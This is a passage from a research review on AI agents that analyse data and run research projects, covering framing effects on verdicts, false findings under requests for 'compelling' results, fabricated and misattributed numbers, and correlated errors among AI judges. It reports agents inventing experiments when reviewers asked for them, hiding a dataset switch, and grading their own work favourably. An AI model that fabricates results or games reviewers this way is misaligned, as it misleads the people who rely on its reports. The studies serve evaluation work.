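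*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) re-examined 204 of the football runs and also found that the choice of standard error was more closely tied to the verdict than any other choice. Together, though, the choices it tracked predicted only 29% of the variation in verdicts in runs held out of the calculation. Rare choices, combinations of choices, and differences in how agents read similar numbers may explain some of the rest.

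Each agent had to answer "supported" or "not supported", and "not supported" also covered inconclusive evidence. The study therefore cannot measure hedging, and many of the agents that account for a 66-point gap may have moved only from "inconclusive" to "supported", rather than from one firm conclusion to its opposite.

### What the auditor removed

Early trial runs showed why the analyses needed an audit. A technical fault kept some agents from opening their data files, yet they wrote confident reports with invented results. Others recalled the published answer to the football question and reported it.

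The auditor read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output. It checked whether the reported numbers came from actual calculations, scored the methods, and rated the run as compliant or as having minor issues, major issues or serious failures. The researchers kept runs that received one of the top two ratings and reported an estimate, a confidence interval, a p-value and a verdict. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. The table shows the percentage excluded.

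| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Enthusiastic | Confirmation-seeking | Strong confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The audit removed many of the more aggressive analyses, such as those that tried one specification after another or dropped part of the sample to change the result. This reduced the differences in p-values between the framings. But many of the Qwen runs failed because the report was cut short or the agent used the wrong variable, so not every exclusion was a case of bias.

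Even so, 43% of the runs with the strong confirmation-seeking prompt passed the audit. The auditor had the whole conversation, presumably including the instruction to find support by any means. But its task was to judge whether each analysis was acceptable, and a carefully chosen analysis can meet that standard.

There is little evidence that the auditor was accurate. Two of the researchers read a sample of the runs and found no disagreement serious enough to change their main conclusions, but they don't report the sample size or the rate of agreement. In just under 1% of analyses, the agent misread the direction of the result, for instance by calling a hypothesis supported when the estimate went against it. The auditor did not catch these errors consistently, so the researchers corrected them with a simple program that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction.

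Bertran and colleagues describe the auditor as distinct from the analyst models, but it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. Its runs were excluded least often, and language models are known to favour text that resembles their own. It rejected nearly half of its own strong confirmation-seeking runs, so it was not simply lenient with itself, but an outside auditor would have made the comparison between models more convincing.

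### Beliefs without orders to search

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a stated belief is enough to change the result. The main question they gave the agents was how immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. One group of agents read a short description of a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws, and another read about a scientist who wants looser ones. Both groups were told to analyse the data rigorously, and neither was told to reach a particular answer. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the hundred as its main finding.

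Human teams had already analysed the same survey, and the estimates from teams with opposing views on immigration differed on average by 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The gap between the two groups of agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. Among both humans and agents, the side that favoured immigration tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare.

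That comparison makes the agents look more moderate than the humans, but verdicts usually depend on statistical significance. A result is significant when its z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is above about 2 or below about −2. The average z-statistics of the two groups of agents differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

Agents with opposing beliefs also reported different results on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. On immigration, the gap persisted when Miao and colleagues had every agent estimate the same quantity and when they replaced the agents with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4.

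In the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap widened as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose which result to report. For example, two agents both found a small negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent took this as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted it, and decided to adjust for them. This objection was reasonable, and the other agent could have raised it too. Neither had misread the numbers, but only the agent whose result conflicted with its belief looked for a reason to doubt it.

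The set-up pushed the agents somewhat harder than "belief alone" suggests. The descriptions also said that the scientist approaches analysis from this perspective, and every round began with a reminder of it. The agents had to fit a hundred models and report one, which gave them plenty of room to be selective. The effect might be much smaller if an agent were told about the belief only once and ran only one analysis.

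GPT-5.4 reviewed 160 analyses and passed 137 (86%), and the pass rates for opposing beliefs did not differ significantly. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and a majority passed 31. These reviewers did not agree closely with each other, and GPT-5.4 matched the majority verdict on 28 of the 40. A reviewer that passed everything would have matched the majority on 31, so this is weak evidence that the AI review could tell good analyses from bad ones.

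The reviewers worked from summaries of the method and did not see the other 99 models. The sample summaries omit even the estimate. The review is therefore a reasonable approximation of what a careful reader can check in a published paper, and such a reader would have had no reason to reject most of these reports.

### Data with nothing to find

With real survey data, nobody knows the right answer, so a gap between agents cannot show which of them is wrong. Miao and colleagues therefore shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years. This removed any true link to welfare attitudes, so the correct conclusion was that there was no effect. The two groups of agents still differed in the expected direction, by 0.8 points instead of the 2.0 found with the real data. Chance patterns in the shuffled data cannot explain this difference, because both groups analysed the same file. But it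 is a difference between averages, so it does not show how many agents would have declared the effect real.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, come closer to testing the verdict. They gave four current agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis fixed in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 88%, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98%. An analyst would reach 54% by running 15 independent tests and reporting the best, and 88% by running 41.

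The agents were asked for a finding, and a more neutral question might have led them to report fewer. But people do ask for interesting findings, and the right reply here was that the data contained none. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to include.

### What one reported analysis can tell a judge

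Suppose a judge sees only a report of a significant result and thought beforehand that the effect was as likely as not. If the analyst ran one test fixed in advance, with 80% power, a significant result is 16 times more probable when the effect is real than when it is not (0.80/0.05). The judge should now be about 94% sure. If the analyst was an agent that finds significance in 54% of datasets with no effect, the ratio is at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, and the judge should be no more than 65% sure. For an agent with a rate of 88%, the figure is 53%, and the report has told the judge almost nothing. (An extremely small p-value would be more informative than this calculation allows.)

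The two reports could be identical. A judge could calculate the interval correctly, apply a pre-set rule and word the conclusion with the right caution, and still be misled, because the report omits the analyses that came out differently.

Reports also omit some of the choices behind the analysis they present. From the written reports alone, Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the decisions they had found in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. Only 7% to 9% of decisions were never mentioned, so much of the shortfall probably comes from vague descriptions or from mistakes by the language models that extracted the decisions. The agents' reports were slightly more complete than the human ones, though only 19 human teams had supplied code to compare.

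### Reporting a distribution of conclusions

Bertran and colleagues propose that researchers run many AI analysts, audit them, and report the full range of results instead of just one. Cui and Alexander also recommend repeated runs, using language models from at least two companies. Repeated runs are now cheap, since a full run of a hundred models in the immigration study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

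Miao and colleagues use this spread to calculate what they call an m-value for a reported result. The calculation requires a large set of analyses of the same data, and they used 4,392 that agents had tried and that had passed the AI review. The m-value is double the share of analyses with a result at least as low as the reported one or the share with a result at least as high, whichever is smaller. If 1.5% of the analyses give a result at least as low, the m-value is 0.03. Unlike a p-value, which takes the analysis as fixed, an m-value shows how unusual the result is compared with those from other analyses of the same data.

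In the immigration study, the middle 95% of the agents' analyses had z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, a range that includes significant effects in both directions. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, so a reader who trusted one interval would have missed most of the uncertainty.

Of the human teams' analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, when 5% would be expected if they had been random draws from the agents' set. Miao and colleagues regard the excess among significant results as consistent with selective reporting, but it could have other causes. About a fifth of the human analyses used kinds of model that the agents never tried. Some of the extreme results may also be mistakes, since the human analyses, unlike the agents', apparently had not been reviewed for major errors.

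An unusual analysis can also be the best one. In the invented football example, a correct standard error makes the result non-significant. If 70 of 100 agents overlook the repeated rows, the distribution will show 70% support for a claim that the data do not establish. In the real football runs, the choice of standard error was the one most closely tied to the verdict, and some standard errors are often technically better than others. Counting every analysis that passes a lenient review treats such errors as reasonable differences of opinion. Adding runs will not help if the models tend to make the same error.

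The spread also depends on which analysts are included. Miao and colleagues pooled equal numbers of runs from pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents. A different mixture would have shifted the middle of the distribution and therefore every m-value, although repeating the exercise with GPT-5.4 gave similar rankings. Using a fixed list of possible choices does not solve the problem. When Bertran and colleagues extracted decisions from the football runs that Balaji and colleagues re-examined, about a third did not fit their own list.

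Gunsilius and colleagues address the narrower problem of how far an agent's search has distorted one p-value. Unlike a person, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Their method draws many smaller samples from the data, runs the agent's chosen analysis on each, and separates the samples where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one from the rest. The agent then starts afresh on samples from both groups, and the researchers count how often it chooses the same analysis. If it does so more often on the samples with small p-values, the reported p-value is too low.

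The correction multiplies the p-value by the agent's rate of choosing that analysis on the favourable samples, divided by its overall rate. If an agent is nearly twice as likely to choose an analysis on favourable samples as it is overall, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings back to near 5%. When GPT-6 Luna analysed the immigration data, it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis on the minimum wage data.

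The method needs access to the original agent, its prompt and the data, so a reader with only the paper cannot use it. It also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that no person changed the prompt after seeing early results. A corrected p-value applies only to the analysis the agent chose, and other defensible analyses may still give different results.

Giving the analysts more detailed instructions reduces the spread. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw fit. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result, but this agreement does not show whether the team made the right choices.

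## Whole research projects run and reported by agents

Unlike an agent that only analyses somebody else's data, an agent in charge of a whole project also decides which experiments to run, how large to make them and when to stop. It can therefore test a good idea too weakly and wrongly reject it, even if it reports every number correctly.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers from the original papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Unlike a test with mock results, it has no verdict that the experimenter knows to be right, but the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

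### Two questions, six days each

The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers. The alarm was supposed to use the model's internal workings.

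Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, in the open-source program OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 to spend on model use, a separate budget for computing, and access to the web. Each could also delegate work to subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in three times, to fix a software fault, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for more readable drafts.

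The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, thought the agent had picked its traits and data without good reason. He also suspected that its main measure was circular. The agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait, so the count could rise without any deeper change in behaviour.

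In the paper on the alarm, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". In his experience the signals the agent tried do fail, so a conclusion limited to those signals would have been sound.

The agent's reviewing subagent had made the same objection, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". So the model could recognise the overclaim when reviewing the paper, yet the claim stayed in. In fifteen rounds of revision, the subagents never recommended acceptance. That doesn't prove they were good judges, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had reviewed early drafts more favourably.

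Both agents responded to the criticism mostly by narrowing claims and adding caveats rather than starting again, until Africa found the prose "dense and heavily hedged". GPT-6 Astra did something similar when Liao and colleagues asked it to make paragraphs hold up under review. The paper on the alarm shows that heavily hedged writing can still contain a serious overclaim.

The logs contained other failures. The agents forgot instructions as the days went on, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Both agents also misjudged their resources and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

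### Giving up marketable claims

Seven of the eleven colleagues expected the agents to report results selectively, and four expected them to misreport an experiment. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a more attractive conclusion. Instead, the agents started with marketable claims and dropped them when the results contradicted them.

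The agent working on personality traits had planned to report that trained traits carry over to behaviour outside the training, but it dropped this claim after an early test found no effect. It later compared its method with a rival method, giving both the same amount of training, and reported that the result overturned its paper's new main claim. In its last hours it ran a nine-hour experiment on a new method, which failed, and it recorded the failure.

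The other agent briefly had a result that seemed to reverse its negative finding, but it checked the statistics and found an error. This looks like honest work, though the agent had already committed to a negative paper and may have checked the result because it didn't fit. The agents in the immigration study looked harder for faults in results that conflicted with their assigned beliefs, and one example isn't enough to rule out the same habit here. The main agents, which were instructed to double-check their subagents' work, also caught five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result.

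By contrast, when Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for a "compelling" finding, the agents usually reported one, though the data contained none. The request probably explains part of the difference. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a publishable paper, but they also provided reviewers and instructions to verify results. They had only two main runs, so they can show that agents sometimes give up attractive claims, but not how often.

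### Did the agents settle too early?

Some collaborators on the study argued that settling on a negative result prematurely resembles reward hacking, which means earning credit without doing the intended task. Kirgis and colleagues use the term only when a paper misleads its reviewer into giving a high score to an unsupported claim. The agents did not reward hack by that definition, because their own reviewers kept rejecting the papers.

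The definition does not settle whether the agents stopped too soon, but judging from the logs, they appear to have done so. The agent working on personality traits planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours. After some positive results from the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. Its instructions set aside 48 hours for exploration but allowed a subagent to end that period early.

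A failed test is stronger evidence against an idea when the test has more power. Suppose an idea has an even chance of working. Finding no significant effect lowers that chance to about 17% if the test has 80% power, but only to about 48% if it has 14% power, as the 100-question experiment did. With power that low, the agent should call the result inconclusive and run a larger test. The power of the agents' early tests is unknown, but those tests used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Africa thought one of the tests found no effect largely because the datasets were small.

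The task also made a negative paper more likely, because each agent had to submit something and could not report that it had no answer. That may explain why the agents wrote up negative results, but it doesn't explain why they left so much time and money unused. The collaborators disagree about whether the underlying weakness is a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early conclusion, and two runs are too few to settle the question. The agents treated weak evidence against an idea as if it were strong, but they reported the outcome candidly, so there is little reason to suspect deceit.

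Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left when it began to test one at scale. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and, like the first agent, reported a negative finding from underpowered experiments, so unused money cannot fully explain the weak tests. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

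The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They also co-authored the evaluation, and some of its leaders are known to doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. All this could have made the scores harsher. This possible bias matters less for the main objection to the alarm paper, because anyone can see that six failed attempts do not rule out a seventh approach.

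### Numbers attached to the wrong experiment

A larger test with newer models found many more reporting errors. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 papers following up on research by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

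The figure of 114 needs careful interpretation, because a paper fails the check if it fails any one of about 18 criteria. An agent with an independent 5% chance of failing each criterion would fail the whole check about 60% of the time. A paper also fails whether its fault is minor or serious. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that claimed ten repeated runs when it had completed nine, which changes the standard error by only about 5%. An invented experiment is a much worse fault, and it leads to the same result on the check.

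The result also depends on the judge. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and passed 11 of its own 15 but only 10 of the other 120. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, whereas Astra had passed 6. Favouritism alone is unlikely to explain why Astra's own papers did so well, since Claude Opus 5.5 also found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI models.

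Alfaqeeh and colleagues then took 256 individual numbers from 18 papers and looked for the source of each in the agent's files. One researcher labelled all of them and a second independently labelled 48, and their labels agreed closely. Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results.

| What the researchers found | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files contain this value for the result described | 158 |
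| The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| No source in the available files | 6 |

The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues' figures imply that about a quarter to a third of reported results lacked proper support. In one paper, the agent reported the baseline method's fidelity, 0.9992, as that of its new method. In another, it reported the result of a single run as the average of three. Mistakes like these can reverse a verdict about which method is better.

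Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is a major failure in this benchmark and that numbers with no source are a minority, at about one in five after weighting. The second conclusion is weaker than it appears, because research files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match one of them by chance. One figure in the sample, 1.57, matched only a record of how many seconds a step had taken.

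To test their checker, Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong and searched the files again. Even with large data dumps excluded, 72% of the altered numbers matched something. At that rate, about 38 of the 53 unsupported numbers would have matched by chance if all of them had been invented, but 48 matched. That result is consistent with about two-thirds being real numbers in the wrong place and a third coming from elsewhere, such as invention or typing errors. This estimate is rough, partly because the altered numbers were close to real results and so may have matched unusually often. A missing source also doesn't prove fabrication, since the agent may have calculated a value and never saved it.

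Whether an agent misattributes a result or describes an experiment it never ran, the reported number gives the reader no reason to believe the claim. Inserting results into the paper automatically would prevent many misattributions, but an agent could still write about made-up experiments.

The checker links numbers to claims by comparing the words around a reported number with the label on each matching result. One agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and its files listed 0.87487 under a label with those words, so the checker approved the number. The match must also score higher than ten slightly altered versions of the number. Of the 85 numbers the checker approved, 78 were correct. But it approved only about a third of the properly supported numbers, so when it doesn't approve a number, that is weak evidence that the number is unsupported.

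Claude Opus 5.5 judged the same numbers from the surrounding text and the three best matches. It accepted more of the supported numbers than the checker did (95%), but also more of the unsupported ones (19 of 53, compared with 7). This was easier than judging a whole experiment, since the model only had to decide whether a result it was shown was the one described.

### An earlier system that invented experiments

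Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, had better evidence of fabrication because they built the system they studied and compared its papers with its code and results. The system takes a published paper and its code, tries to improve on the method and writes up the outcome. It used Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and GPT-4o, all released by May 2025, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models.

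The developers chose the best of six papers for each of three starting points. The chosen papers still made claims about figures that the figures did not support. They also described side experiments that never took place, although the writing agent had explicit instructions not to include such experiments. The invented material was in secondary analyses, not the main results, which makes it easier to miss.

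AI reviews could lead the writing agent to invent more results. When a reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, the agent often made them up, and the paper's score rose. For one starting point, the highest-scoring papers contained more false numbers and claims than the one the developers selected. Giving the agent a detailed, well-organised summary of the real results helped more than telling it not to invent any, but neither stopped it entirely.

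The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also faced repeated criticism, and they responded by running new experiments and adding caveats. They used newer models than Jr. AI Scientist did, and they could still run experiments when the reviews arrived. In Jr. AI Scientist, the writing agent received its reviews after the experiments had ended.

### What a judge can detect without the logs

| Fault | From the final table and description | From the files, logs and code |
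|---|---|---|
| Conclusion broader than the tests | Usually, if the agent lists its tests | Yes |
| Idea abandoned after a weak test | Only if the agent reports the failed test and its size | Yes |
| Number from the wrong run or metric | Only if it conflicts with another reported number | Usually, if the files have clear labels |
| Experiment that never ran | Rarely | Usually, but an unsaved result looks the same |
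| Undisclosed change of dataset | Only if the score is implausible | Yes |
| Invalid test procedure | Only if the description includes the faulty step | Yes, with knowledge of the field |

More detailed tables would expose some of the misattributed numbers. Suppose three runs score 88, 90 and 95, and the agent reports 95 as their average. A judge who sees only the reported average has no sign of the error, but one who sees all three scores can calculate the correct average, 91. If the agent copied all three scores from a different method, the judge couldn't detect that from either table.

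An agent can also switch datasets and still report a plausible score. In Luo and colleagues' test with flipped labels, Agent Laboratory once replaced the supplied data with a dataset of its own and reported 66% accuracy. That score was not suspicious, because an honest method could have reached about 70%. According to the logs, the agent made the switch to speed up training or prototyping, but the finished paper did not mention the switch.

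Accurately reported results can still be invalid if the test procedure is wrong. In one task set by Miyai and colleagues, an agent had to tell images of familiar kinds of object from images of unfamiliar ones. The test program processed the images in batches, and each batch contained only one of the two types. The agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the rest of its batch. Those statistics depended on which type the batch contained, so the adjustment could produce a false improvement. The reported numbers could still match the files exactly, and a checker that traced numbers to their sources would approve them. To find the fault, a judge would have to read the code and know that the method must work on one image at a time.

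## Teams of agents as judges

Adding more judges is an obvious remedy for a single agent's mistakes. Several agents can vote on the same results, so that the majority overrules one agent's mistake. They can also criticise each other's judgements before settling on a verdict, or divide the work, with one reading the code while another checks the statistics.

Searches of preprint archives, PubMed and the web found no direct test in which a team and a single agent judged the same mock results, with the right verdict known in advance. The closest experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), tested fact-checking on 300 claims, each with fixed evidence and a known verdict. A small model working alone was right on 186 claims. A vote among five readings by the same model, with the material reordered, was right on about 196, a gain that could be noise. When the model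 played several roles in a panel called the Tribunal, it was right on only 164.

The Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, of which the single judge got 63 right and 69 wrong. Abstaining might therefore be better if a wrong verdict does much more harm than a missing one. The single judge identified seven of the 45 claims on which the evidence conflicted, and the Tribunal identified none. A single judge can also leave many claims undecided. One built on another model, Nemotron, reached a firm verdict on only 79 claims. These results come from checking claims against supplied evidence, which is not quite the same task as reading a table of results.

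### How much a vote adds

Suppose five judges choose between two verdicts, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong whenever three or more judges err, which has a probability of 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or 5.8%. Now suppose that in half the cases all five share one judgement, perhaps because they learned the same misconception in training. In those cases the team is no better than one judge, so overall the majority is wrong 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8%, or 12.9% of the time. Adding more judges of this kind cannot bring the figure below 10%.

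Shared judgements also make a unanimous vote less reliable. Five independent judges all agree in about a third of cases, and when they do, they are right 99.9% of the time. The judges who share half their judgements all agree in two-thirds of cases, but are then right only 85% of the time, hardly better than a single judge's 80%.

The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges always err on the same cases. In the example it is 0.5. Averaging the votes of n judges with an average correlation of ρ gives about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 therefore give about as much information as 1.7 independent judges.

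Real models overlap about this much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two chatbot answers and compared their picks with trusted ones. The table covers 400 pairs of answers.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members (%) | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
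| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0 |
| All eleven | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

The three leading models come from different companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their vote was barely more accurate than the average member. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the vote was less accurate than the average member (68% compared with 71%), although the scoring counted ties as errors. Adding the small models to the six large ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, but the vote of all eleven was still less accurate than that of the best three. Hossain and colleagues warn that this number does not predict how accurate a vote will be, since a judge whose errors are unusual can still be weak.

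Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap in errors when models judged whether one sentence follows from another. A panel of nine models from seven families was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected for independent judges. On three datasets, the best single model matched or beat the panel.

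That last comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best model without cases whose answers they already know. Qwen3-32B was best on one of the datasets and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. A panel can also outperform all its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 versions of a judge that labels products for online shops were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, yet together they outperformed every individual version. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

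Some of the errors Kohli counted may not be errors. The right answer for each item was the majority opinion of 100 people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. Models that all sided with a reasonable minority would appear to share an error. Mock results would avoid this problem because the right verdict would follow from how the experimenter made the data. Nobody has measured error correlations on such data. They could be lower where a calculation gives the answer, or higher where models share a statistical misconception.

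Counting the votes of similar judges as separate observations can also produce a false finding. In one comparison by Hossain and colleagues, ten judges voted on 100 pairs. Counting all 1,000 votes separately gives a z-statistic of 2.03 for the difference (p-value about 0.04), while counting each pair once gives 1.52 (p-value about 0.13). Safety assessors can make the same mistake by counting several related tests as separate evidence, as can analysts who treat repeated rows about one footballer as independent.

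### Critics with the same evidence

Criticism could help where voting does not, since one good objection should outweigh four careless endorsements. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research system that has a panel of agents examine finished experiments, because an agent tends to confirm hypotheses it proposed itself. An Optimist points out the strong findings, a Skeptic challenges the statistics, and a Methodologist checks whether the experiment is reproducible and whether test data leaked into training. A fourth agent then separates supported from unsupported claims before any writing begins.

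Whether an objection changes the verdict depends on the rule for combining opinions. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents in which only the sceptic has a veto. But the majority rule comes before the veto, so the sceptic cannot overturn the other two when they agree that the evidence supports a claim. The agent in the alarm project likewise kept its central claim even though its reviewing subagent objected.

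Agents may also give up a correct minority view too easily. In Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, the researcher Zou said that "all the agents are trying to be too agreeable" and that groups of them look for a compromise even when every member knows that one of them is the expert.

Giving an agent a role changes what it looks for, but not the material it can see. A Skeptic that sees only the report cannot find an unreported fault in the scoring script, however hostile its instructions. The auditor of the referee analyses, by contrast, had each agent's full transcript. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a vote counts endorsements without testing the claim, and advises panels to decline to choose when the support is insufficient, the vote is unstable, or the leading answer fails an independent check.

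A stricter voting rule makes a panel withhold approval more often. *Theoria* (2026) compares rules for combining three automatic checkers, each of which can certify a solution to a hard exam problem or withhold approval.

| Rule for certifying | Solutions certified | Correct (%) | Share of all problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one checker approves | 140 | 89.3 | 76 |
| At least two approve | 109 | 93.6 | 59 |
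| All three approve | 67 | 97.0 | 36 |

The best single checker was right on 98 of the 105 solutions it certified (93.3%), so the majority rule, at 93.6%, was barely more accurate. Requiring unanimity raised accuracy to 97.0% but left nearly two-thirds of the problems without a verdict. The difference between the two rules is also based on very few mistakes, seven under the majority rule and two under unanimity.

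### One market, 150 analysts

Judges can also disagree because they answered different questions. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. A hundred agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fifty on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had to estimate how six features of the market had changed and test each change against the hypothesis of no change. The agents worked in isolation because some had been able to read each other's reports in a trial run.

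Each agent then received written critiques from two AI reviewers and revised its work. Finally, each agent read the five reports that AI reviewers had scored highest, after which it could revise its work again. The table gives the range containing the middle half of the first estimates, then the width of the equivalent range at each stage. All figures are in percent per year.

| Feature | Middle half of first estimates | Width at first | After critiques | After example papers |
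|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.7 to +1.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | −6.6 to −6.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread (a dealer's gross profit on a trade) | +2.3 to +7.6 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Trading volume | −4.6 to +6.1 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Volatility within the day | +3.0 to +3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −13.2 to −2.9 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 2.1 |

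Most of the large differences came from the choice of what to measure. 90 agents measured trading volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of nearly 5%. Both answers can be correct, since the price of a share rose steeply over the decade. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 points. The instructions defined the quoted spread exactly, and all 150 agents found that it declined. Their estimates of the decline differed slightly, mainly because some agents fitted the trend to the spread itself and others to its logarithm.

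The choice of measure also depended on the model. To judge market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price change predicts the next, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. 80% of the Opus agents measured trading volume in dollars, compared with 50% of the Sonnet agents. A majority vote of five Opus agents would therefore report growth about 94% of the time, and a vote of five Sonnet agents about half the time. A reader who saw only the Opus vote might mistake it for a firm finding about the market, though it mostly reflects which measure Opus agents tend to choose.

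The critiques did not make the agents' estimates more alike. Agents did respond to them, and 42% changed the name of a measure, but about as many moved away from the middle as towards it. The critiques might still have improved individual analyses, but this can't be checked because the right answer isn't known.

The example papers had a much stronger effect, but they did not always reduce the spread. Gao and Xiao report that it shrank by 80% to 99% "within converging measure families", which excludes the measures on which agents did not converge. Across all six features, the spread shrank for three, grew for two and stayed the same for trading volume, even though 136 of the 150 agents changed how they measured volume. Of these, 78 switched from dollars to shares and 41 from shares to dollars. The example papers were split over how to measure volume, and it is hard to see what an agent could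 have learned from them that would justify switching in both directions.

### When agreement is evidence

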